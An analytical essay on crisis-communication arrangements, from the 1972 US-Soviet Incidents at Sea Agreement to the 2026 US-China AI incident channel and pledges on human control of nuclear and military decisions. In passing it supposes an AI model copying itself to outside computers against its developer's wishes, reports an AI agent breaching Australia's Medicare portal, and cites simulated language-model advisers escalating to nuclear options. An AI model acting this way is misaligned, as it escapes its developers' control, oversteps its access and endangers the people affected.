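The hotline gave leaders a way to discuss an incident but did nothing to prevent one. American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other in the 1960s, and in 1967 their warships collided on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The collisions caused only dents and broken guardrails, and Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, thinks they were probably accidents. Even so, Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that American captains might be allowed to use weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, publicly warned of what could follow if ships began shooting whenever they collided.

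The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs handled the negotiations away from political attention and needed only two nine-day sessions, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Gorshkov and John Warner, the American navy secretary, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

The agreement works in four steps, beginning with rules of conduct, which Pedrozo (2012) lists in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision and must not disrupt the other side's formations. A ship spying on another must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. The rules allow spying and do not limit how many ships or weapons either side has.

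Captains who meet at sea use an agreed code to tell each other what they are doing. The two navies extended the code during the first year, adding, for example, a signal that a ship was carrying out oceanographic work. Each side must also generally give three to five days' notice of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

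If something goes wrong, the wronged navy complains to the other navy through the naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy at an embassy. This keeps the complaint out of the foreign ministries.

Finally, delegations from the two navies meet every year, alternating between the capitals, to review the past year's incidents in private. The first review led to a 1973 protocol banning simulated attacks on merchant ships and other non-military vessels. At a review in the 1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. An American diplomat who took part called this unheard of in arms control, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

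The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans complained of repeated violations against the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets could then claim a breach and demand a renegotiation, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the usual lavish entertainment (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

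The reviews also helped with a 1988 dispute outside the agreement, which applies only to the high seas. Two American warships entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another state's waters if they do no harm. Soviet ships deliberately rammed them. According to McKinney (2019), in *Book Reviews*, the American admiral agreed at the annual review a few months later that such operations were needlessly provocative, and then advised his government to back off. In 1989 Moscow acknowledged the right of passage, and Washington accepted that it no longer needed to assert the right there.

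The agreement avoided most of the usual obstacles to arms control. Each navy could see violations as they happened, without inspecting bases, and a captain who harassed the other side could expect the same treatment in return. Neither country had to give up any ships, and both had crews at risk.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes these figures, which come without a definition of an incident, from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018), Winkler's history of the agreement lists just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, involving Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces. That is about seven a year up to 2016, far fewer than Pedrozo's figures, so the two counts must use different thresholds or cover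 different kinds of event. The claim that incidents became much less frequent is better supported than any particular percentage. John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

Nearly all of this evidence is American. McKinney criticises Winkler for using almost no Russian sources, which leaves it unclear whether Soviet officers saw the same decline or thought they had been at fault.

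Other changes could also have reduced the number of incidents. Relations were improving in 1972, and Nixon's planned trip to Moscow gave the negotiators a deadline. Soviet captains, many of them inexperienced in the 1960s, had more practice by the 1970s. New international collision rules took effect in 1977. Governments also tend to negotiate after an unusually bad period, which might have ended without an agreement.

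Better relations cannot be the whole explanation. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab–Israeli war, without a serious incident. In 1983, when relations were poor, Lehman said the agreement was still working. He said that some kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at a review, and that American pilots had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. These examples are better evidence than the totals because they link a change in behaviour to a particular meeting.

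The agreement has also lasted. The navies did not hold their usual spring meeting in 1985, after the killing of an American officer in East Germany, but they met that November. They still held annual talks in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). The agreement was still in force in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The US–China military links

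In January 1998, China and the United States signed their own agreement on military safety at sea, which provides for regular consultations between their defence ministries. That April, they announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. They added a defence telephone link in 2008, after years of American requests, and agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015.

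The defence link is slower than the word "hotline" suggests. One capital requests a call, the other decides whether to accept, and officials then arrange a time. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023), the recipient has at least 48 hours to respond, although the two sides can talk immediately. David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but that when the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened.

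These are the best-known American attempts to make contact, drawn from Fortune and from Freeman and McFarland.

| Date | Event | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | US reconnaissance plane and Chinese fighter collide | Foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
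| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | Nobody picks up; officials talk about 24 hours later |
| 2020 | China fears a US attack before the American election | China's top general speaks to his US counterpart, who reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Senior US defence officials cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | Defence minister refuses the US defence secretary's call |

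The table is weaker evidence against hotlines than it looks. The ambassador's call in 2001 was ordinary diplomacy, and the defence link did not exist until 2008. Successful calls are also more likely to stay secret than failed ones. But the 2023 refusal is clear. China's defence ministry publicly explained that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

### Why China does not answer

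Chinese officials worry that hotlines encourage recklessness. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China's coast, and Beijing wants them to stop. If a phone call could settle any accident, the Americans might come closer and more often. If a hotline halved the chance that an encounter led to fighting, but the United States responded by tripling its patrols, the overall risk of fighting would rise by half. Freeman and McFarland compare hotlines, as Beijing sees them, to "seatbelts for speeders". This worry would explain China's reluctance whether or not hotlines have increased American patrols.

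Leaving a call unanswered can also be a bargaining tactic. According to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, Chinese military writing treats an unavoidable crisis as something to exploit, so taking a call early could look like giving in. Wang Xue, a researcher at Nanjing University, writes that China deliberately refuses and delays calls to show resolve. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* concludes that an unanswered call means Chinese leaders see no immediate danger of escalation.

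Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing values the leverage it gains from silence at 8 and the harm from a war at 1,000. If it thinks silence makes war 0.5 percentage points more likely, the expected harm is 5, so it does not answer the phone. If it thinks silence adds 5 percentage points, the expected harm is 50, so it answers. Chinese commanders took the call in 2020, when they thought an attack might be close, but they probably did not expect a war over a balloon in 2023.

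On this view, one side may gain by leaving the other waiting, so a hotline is not always a pure coordination problem. Leaving a call unanswered is risky even if Beijing usually judges the danger correctly, because the caller may know something Beijing does not. For example, the caller may know that a missile launch was an accident or, on a future AI incident channel, that operators have lost control of a system. Beijing cannot take that information into account if it does not answer.

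Chinese officials may also lack the authority to talk. The defence minister mainly conducts military diplomacy and, as of the Jamestown Foundation's 2024 analysis, did not sit on the commission that controls the armed forces. Junior officers who spoke to Americans on their own initiative could be accused of being under foreign influence. Officials do not want to speak until the top leadership has settled on a position, which can take days. A text link might help, because a duty officer could confirm that a message had arrived without answering it.

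### What differed from the Soviet case

The Soviet Union and the United States both wanted their navies to sail freely around the world, but China and the United States disagree about whether foreign forces may carry out military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of a coast, where the coastal state has special economic rights. A rule about how closely a spy ship may approach is of limited use to a government that thinks the ship should not be there. The 2014 rules repeat some of the language of the 1972 agreement, including a ban on simulated attacks, yet confrontations have continued. Pedrozo adds that most of the Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from fisheries agencies, coastal patrol agencies and civilian boats, which an agreement between navies would not have covered.

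The American and Soviet navies also used their channel routinely, in private, and kept it open during political crises. The US–China maritime agreement also provides for confidential consultations, but Beijing has repeatedly suspended military contacts to show displeasure, often over Taiwan. Both governments now publicise dangerous encounters, which makes it harder for an admiral to admit a mistake. The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests that the rank of the parties matters too. Warner and Gorshkov signed on behalf of their national leaders, whereas the Chinese agreements are between defence ministries, which the party leadership can easily overrule.

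The two sides are also unequally exposed to accidents. Most dangerous encounters take place near China, so safety rules mainly protect American forces operating there. Hu Bo, of Peking University, argues that the weaker side cannot safely be as open as the stronger one. Some Americans, meanwhile, have resisted treating China as an equal. Pedrozo opposed a new incidents agreement in 2012 partly because it would have treated China's navy as a peer when the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none in service. As Chinese forces operate further from home, they may come to need the protection of safety rules too.

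These differences occur together, so comparing the two relationships cannot show which difference matters most. China's hotlines with India help somewhat. The two armies have at least six along their disputed border, and local commanders can use them to call each other immediately, without the 48-hour procedure. Soldiers on both sides face the same danger from a misunderstanding, and their commanders have the authority to talk. The Jamestown Foundation's evidence that these lines calm minor clashes is thin because it comes from Indian press reports. But China was willing to set them up while the two countries still disagreed about where the border runs, so rivals can agree on hotlines without first settling the underlying dispute.

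## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Both promises are political commitments. By early December the two presidents had discussed AI again, but neither government appears to have published rules for the channel or announced that it was open.

### From Geneva to Beijing

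The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, describes the results as modest. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry, and they released no joint statement. The presidents reached an understanding on nuclear weapons in November 2024, but officials did not hold a second round of AI talks before Joe Biden left office.

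In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) link the stall to the make-up of the delegations. They want each side to send senior officials together with technical experts. Both are needed because a diplomat may not know how testers measure a model's ability to attack a network, and an engineer cannot commit a government to anything. But better delegations would still have had the same dispute over restrictions, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

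Official talks resumed under Donald Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House did not formally announce the plan at first, but Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, more or less confirmed it in public remarks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

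Unofficial contacts had continued in the meantime. Brookings and Tsinghua University had led talks on AI in national security for seven years by July 2026, when Brookings published a discussion of them in *The Beijing Brief*. Some specialists in each country therefore already knew their counterparts.

### The proposal in New York

In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. But when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters on 20 September, they also discussed tariffs and investment. China's commerce ministry called the AI part a "first dialogue" held within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth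 round, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The ministry must have meant the first within those consultations, since officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI.

Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a line of communication, not as anything like a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Before the meeting, the newspaper Nikkei had described a longer American agenda that included cyberattacks directed by AI, the misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and a request that AI laboratories in both countries share information about threats.

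The Chinese side did not publicly respond to the proposal. Li said the talks had been "not bad". The state news agency Xinhua described the exchanges as candid and constructive in a report that China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The delegations agreed to meet again about AI but did not set a date, place or format.

Meanwhile, Trump was rejecting AI rules in public. He told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, hours before he received President Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He named the Justice Department as America's guardrail. Later that day, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The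 U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took the contrast between Trump's posts and Bessent's proposal as an early sign that the administration's public position differed from its private diplomacy.

An incident channel is compatible with both positions, however. It does not stop any company from building or selling anything, so a president who opposes limits on AI can accept one. Xi could accept it too, as a modest step towards the human control he called for. The lack of restrictions probably made the proposal easier to agree on, but it also means the channel does little by itself to make AI systems safer.

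### Two versions of the September agreement

The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint text. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the fact sheet's passage on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version the next day, as the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

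| | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue |
| Scope | Views on the risks and benefits of SI | Views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
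| Channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but China's own English text uses only "AI". This could matter because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. An official who read "SI incidents" in that sense might conclude that an accident with an ordinary chatbot did not qualify.

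The dates also differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both texts call the coming meeting the "next exchange", which suggests both governments counted New York as the first.

Both versions record, very briefly, a decision to create the channel at a later time. The 1963 hotline memorandum settled the technical details and the costs, and the line opened ten weeks after the signing. The US and Chinese governments had published nothing comparable about the AI channel ten weeks after the September summit.

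Both countries have also signed the Carolina Principles. China's list of the September outcomes does not mention them, so the list is not evidence that the principles define the channel's purpose.

### Did the November session take place?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of 18–19 November. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the two sides had agreed to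 establish the incident channel, which is how the September texts had described it.

An exchange on testing before release would have gone further than the September texts, which provide only for exchanging views. It would also have been harder to carry out, since Bucknall and colleagues count evaluations among the riskier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Two governments can still compare general practice, such as how long before release they test a model and who sees the results, without showing each other the tests.

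The presidents met on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition. He gave no details of the guardrails, Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A declaration the two leaders issued with Russia's president on the same day contained no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

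It is unclear whether the promised session took place. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the "next exchange", since Bessent had tied the dialogue to their meeting. But public accounts of Shenzhen describe only what the leaders said and mention no meeting of delegations with an agenda and technical experts. Officials may have held one without announcing it. If they did not, the dialogue missed its first deadline, and the presidents could hardly have covered test methods in any depth.

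Trump and Xi are due to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. China's September text confirms that each president intends to attend the summit the other hosts. The Straits Times mentions the Miami meeting but lists no AI business for it. Naming the officials who will run the channel would be an obvious task for the meeting, and it would not require either country to accept a limit on AI.

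### What the governments have left open

When the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. LaRoche also notes the missing criteria in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

"AI incident" could cover very different events. A model might copy itself to outside computers against its developer's wishes. A criminal group might shut down a port using a model that is working as its developer intended. A military drone might misidentify a ship. The developer is likely to notice the first before anyone else, the victim may be the first to notice the second, and the third might belong on a military line. A channel for all three would need different rules for who sends the first message in each case.

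Bessent's threshold, a national security event, lets the sender decide what to report. Governments therefore don't have to report every fault, but they also have an excuse for silence. A government may want to hide an accident at one of its own companies because an alert could embarrass the government, reveal what the company's model can do and invite demands for compensation. The condition that breaches be discovered quickly is the most likely to fail here, because a country that never hears of an incident cannot complain that nobody reported it.

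The governments have also not named the people who will staff the channel. Bessent leads for the United States, but the Treasury does not normally respond to computer intrusions. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, and its commerce ministry reported on the first session in September. Both ministries have experience negotiating with Americans, but neither would be the obvious one to call at night about an AI agent spreading through a power company's network. Chinese officials' reluctance to speak without instructions could also delay replies, unless a duty officer has the authority at least to acknowledge a message.

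The September texts also do not specify what should happen after an alert. The receiving government might want to know which model was involved and how to recognise its activity. It might ask the sender to shut the system down or to confirm that it had not ordered the attack. The sender may be unable to answer for a private company, and some answers would help the receiver build its own cyber weapons.

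### An illustration: the Medicare breach

An incident from 2026 shows how much these details matter. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The US–China channel did not exist then and would not have covered Australia. As an illustration, suppose the portal had belonged to the Chinese government and the channel had been open.

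Under Bessent's threshold, American officials would first have had to decide whether this was a national security event. They might reasonably have concluded that it was not, since the effects were minor. Chinese officials, seeing an American company's agent inside a government health system, might have thought it obviously was. A definition based on the type of event would avoid this disagreement. It might cover any case in which an AI system enters another government's network without permission, whatever the damage. That would produce more alerts about trivial cases, so the sender would also need a way to mark each alert's urgency.

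The delay was between 63 and 121 days, depending on when in June the breach occurred and when in September the notice came. A deadline for governments alone might not have shortened it. If Washington had promised to warn Beijing within 24 hours of learning about an incident, but OpenAI had no duty to tell Washington, the 24 hours might not have started until September. The arrangement needs a deadline for the company as well. If the company had three days to inform its government and the government had one day to pass on the warning, Beijing would have heard within four days of OpenAI discovering the breach. Any time OpenAI took to discover it would add to the total delay.

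The warning would also have needed a designated recipient. A message to the Chinese commerce ministry might have waited while officials worked out who ran the portal. The channel would need a desk in each capital, staffed at all hours by people who can read the other side's messages and know whom to call at both the affected agency and the company. The desks could practise with test messages, but China has a record of answering test calls and not sensitive ones, so a successful test would prove little about how the channel would work in a crisis.

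A prompt alert could do more than help the victim close the hole. Suppose Chinese investigators find the intrusion themselves and think there is a 30 per cent chance that the American government ordered it. Suppose they also believe that Washington would send an alert after 90 per cent of genuine accidents, and after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks as a cover story. If an alert arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

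(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5 per cent.

If no alert arrives, it rises to

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 75 per cent.

Once both sides expect alerts, a failure to send one looks like guilt. Months of silence about a real accident could leave Beijing more suspicious than if the channel had never existed. A vague definition of a reportable incident weakens this effect but also makes the channel less useful. If Beijing believes that US officials dismiss most cases as too small, and so report only 20 per cent of accidents and 10 per cent of attacks, silence raises its estimate of the probability of an attack only from 30 to about 33 per cent.

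The calculation also shows why an alert needs evidence. If Washington would send a reassuring message after 90 per cent of deliberate attacks too, Beijing would learn nothing from it, and its estimate would stay at 30 per cent. Activity logs that are hard to fake could make the alert credible, but they might also reveal how the model works or how the company monitors it. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem on a larger scale in arms inspections. The two governments could reduce it by agreeing in advance on a few items every alert must contain, such as the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used and whether it is still running.

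### Keeping chips out of the talks

Greer said in New York that the AI talks excluded export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Stanciuc, Beijing has pressed to reopen those rules more consistently than anything else. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended leaving out export controls, along with policy on open-source AI and China's access to American models.

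The Geneva talks suggest the main reason to keep export controls out of the channel. If the controls are on the agenda, Chinese officials will press for relief, American officials will refuse, and the argument can take up the meeting. Linking the subjects would also let Beijing ask for chips in return for safety cooperation. Washington would then be trading chips for warnings that China may have its own reasons to send. Keeping the subjects separate gives both sides a chance to agree on something small while the larger dispute continues.

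The exclusion denies China the concession it most wants, so China may see little reason to put effort into the remaining topics. Other governments also doubt that safety and chip policy are separate. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's representative warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. A government that sees the chip controls as an attempt to hold it back may suspect that American questions about accidents at its laboratories serve the same purpose.

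So far, the AI dialogue has stayed separate from US chip restrictions. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still discussed AI with Trump there. But this was an easy test because China had not yet been asked to make any difficult concessions in the dialogue.

Leaving out open-source policy may be harder to sustain. The scientists who met in Singapore in May identified the misuse of open-weight models as a shared concern. If a criminal used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, American officials would presumably want to use the channel. They would then have to discuss a model whose release the two sides had agreed not to question. Officials could exchange facts about the attack without arguing over whether developers should publish such models, but it would be difficult to avoid that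 argument for long.

### The military memorandum

The Chinese text mentions a second line of communication below its eight numbered items. The two armed forces agreed to finish, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on how to prevent crises and stay in contact during them. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described China's one-page statement as "light on details". The statement does not explain what the memorandum would add to the defence telephone link of 2008 or to the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The two sides do not appear to have announced a signing by early December.

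The memorandum is not specifically about AI. Keeping the two lines separate means that an AI channel run by economic officials might survive if Beijing suspended military contacts again. But an incident may require both lines. If an autonomous Chinese drone struck an American ship because of a software fault, commanders would need the military line to prevent retaliation, while the engineers able to explain the fault might be known only to officials on the civilian channel. The two governments could require each desk to copy urgent messages to the other, but the published texts contain no such rule.

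### How much can the channel achieve?

The presidents agreed on the channel without settling their wider disputes, and some specialists think the two should stay separate. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical best practices rather than a negotiation like those over arms control. It would cover cybersecurity, the use of AI to make weapons, and unreliable systems. The argument for this approach is that neither side has to trust the other or verify anything. In the Brookings discussion, Edelman similarly said the unofficial talks take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He named the changing political relationship between the two countries as one of the main obstacles. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also favours cooperation despite distrust, so the idea has support on both sides of the long-running unofficial talks.

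A purely technical exchange is weak because it doesn't require either side to change anything. American and Chinese officials could explain to each other how they test models and then carry on as before. The exchange would have depth only if one side adopted a test or fixed a fault after hearing about it from the other. The annual reviews between the US and Soviet navies during the Cold War produced changes of that kind, but they dealt with specific incidents that both sides had witnessed.

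Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, that the two governments need to talk regularly. They think the regularity of the first meetings matters more than their contents, because officials who have spoken every few months are more likely to pick up the phone in an emergency. Given the history of the defence link, regular contact probably helps only if those officials are also allowed to talk in a crisis.

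Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would go much further. He told the Security Council in September that governments should start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They should then build ways to verify one another's promises, and finally a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead started with alerts, which is easier because a warning line needs no inspectors, but neither side can check whether the other's warnings are complete.

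Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" is a reason to expect little. Fortune also reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the smaller steps worthwhile. One of them, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the new working groups and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. A foreign ministry channel might serve that aim better than one inside the trade talks, where a tariff dispute could interrupt it. But economic officials meet often and have reached agreements while other contacts were frozen. In Shenzhen the two leaders agreed to maintain a tariff truce that expires in January 2027. If the truce collapses and Beijing still answers a message about an AI accident, that will be stronger evidence that the channel works than anything either government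 has announced so far.

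## Agreements on human control of nuclear and military decisions

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Two years later in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi extended this to major military actions in general, according to an American official's interview, the only source for this claim. Neither understanding is legally binding.

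### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Peru. The White House said they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. It said they also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully. China's account of the meeting included the nuclear point too.

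The statement is a political commitment. The presidents signed nothing, and each government published a summary of what they had said. The summaries do not define human control, provide for further meetings or cover what happens if one side changes its mind.

The promise was new for China but not for the United States, which had made a similar, broader one with Britain and France in 2022 at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A month after the Lima meeting, Congress passed a defence act that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

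### Warning, advice and conventional strikes

The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information a leader bases it on. A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 shows why that information matters. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts that watch officer Stanislav Petrov saw signs that five American missiles would strike within about 20 minutes. The sensors had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation.

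Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and his superiors would have decided how to respond. If an AI system had done that job and confidently reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have made the decision themselves, as the Lima statement requires. The 2022 promise would have kept a human in Petrov's role, because it covers every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use.

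Human control can also weaken while a human still formally decides, for example if officials have less time to catch errors. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports an attack once every ten years. If officials have half an hour and recognise 99 per cent of these errors, a mistaken retaliation follows about once in 1,000 years. If they have five minutes and recognise 90 per cent, it follows about once in 100 years. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to decide, and warns that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, cut this to under ten minutes. A country whose satellites can detect the launch may lose less time.

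The statement also allows leaders to take advice from AI, so a president who followed an AI's advice to escalate would still be keeping the Lima promise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A simulation with no real stakes is weak evidence of how a model would perform as one adviser among many.

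So would an armed force that connected its nuclear communications to a network run partly by AI. The American military's Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme uses AI to sort incoming information so that commanders can act faster. Fujimoto and Benz note that it also aims to integrate nuclear command and communications.

The statement also does not cover conventional weapons, even when they are used against nuclear targets. During the Cuban missile crisis, nearly all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet positions, which could have led local Soviet commanders to use nuclear weapons. Brookings concludes that the ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional strikes on nuclear forces.

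### The unofficial talks behind Lima

Diplomats call meetings between scholars and former officials "Track II" to distinguish them from official talks. Participants cannot commit their governments, but they can try out proposed wording and tell officials at home how the other side reacted. Brookings and Tsinghua University convened five years of such talks on AI and national security, which Brookings says laid the groundwork for the Lima statement.

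This is plausible, but Brookings is crediting its own project, and official diplomacy had similar aims. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match the 2022 promise, and American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva that month. Without records of how the two governments agreed on the sentence, outsiders cannot tell how much each influence mattered.

Unofficial talks have contributed to arms control before. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. American participants argued that missile defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Kosygin, the Soviet premier, rejected this argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. Historians give the scientists some of the credit, although both governments also had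 doubts about the technology's cost and performance.

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks continued after Lima. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out an American and a Chinese view of how the two countries could address acceptable uses of AI in national security. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two months later, but the timing alone does not show that the talks influenced them.

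### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

The claim that Trump and Xi agreed on military AI comes from Bessent, who spoke to the television channel CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip and described it in three ways, which AsiaOne quotes. ("SI" here means AI.)

| Bessent's words | What they would cover |
|---|---|
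| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision, however small |
| SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions, from start to finish |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the start of a major operation |

The three versions differ greatly in practice. If a general orders an offensive and 500 drones then choose their own targets, the operation breaks the first version, because the drones make military decisions alone. It probably breaks the second too, since the offensive is a major action, but it satisfies the third, because a human launched it. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". All three versions would presumably cover a nuclear strike, although he did not mention one.

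Public accounts of the military agreement rest on Bessent's remarks to CNBC. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that more than a week later neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

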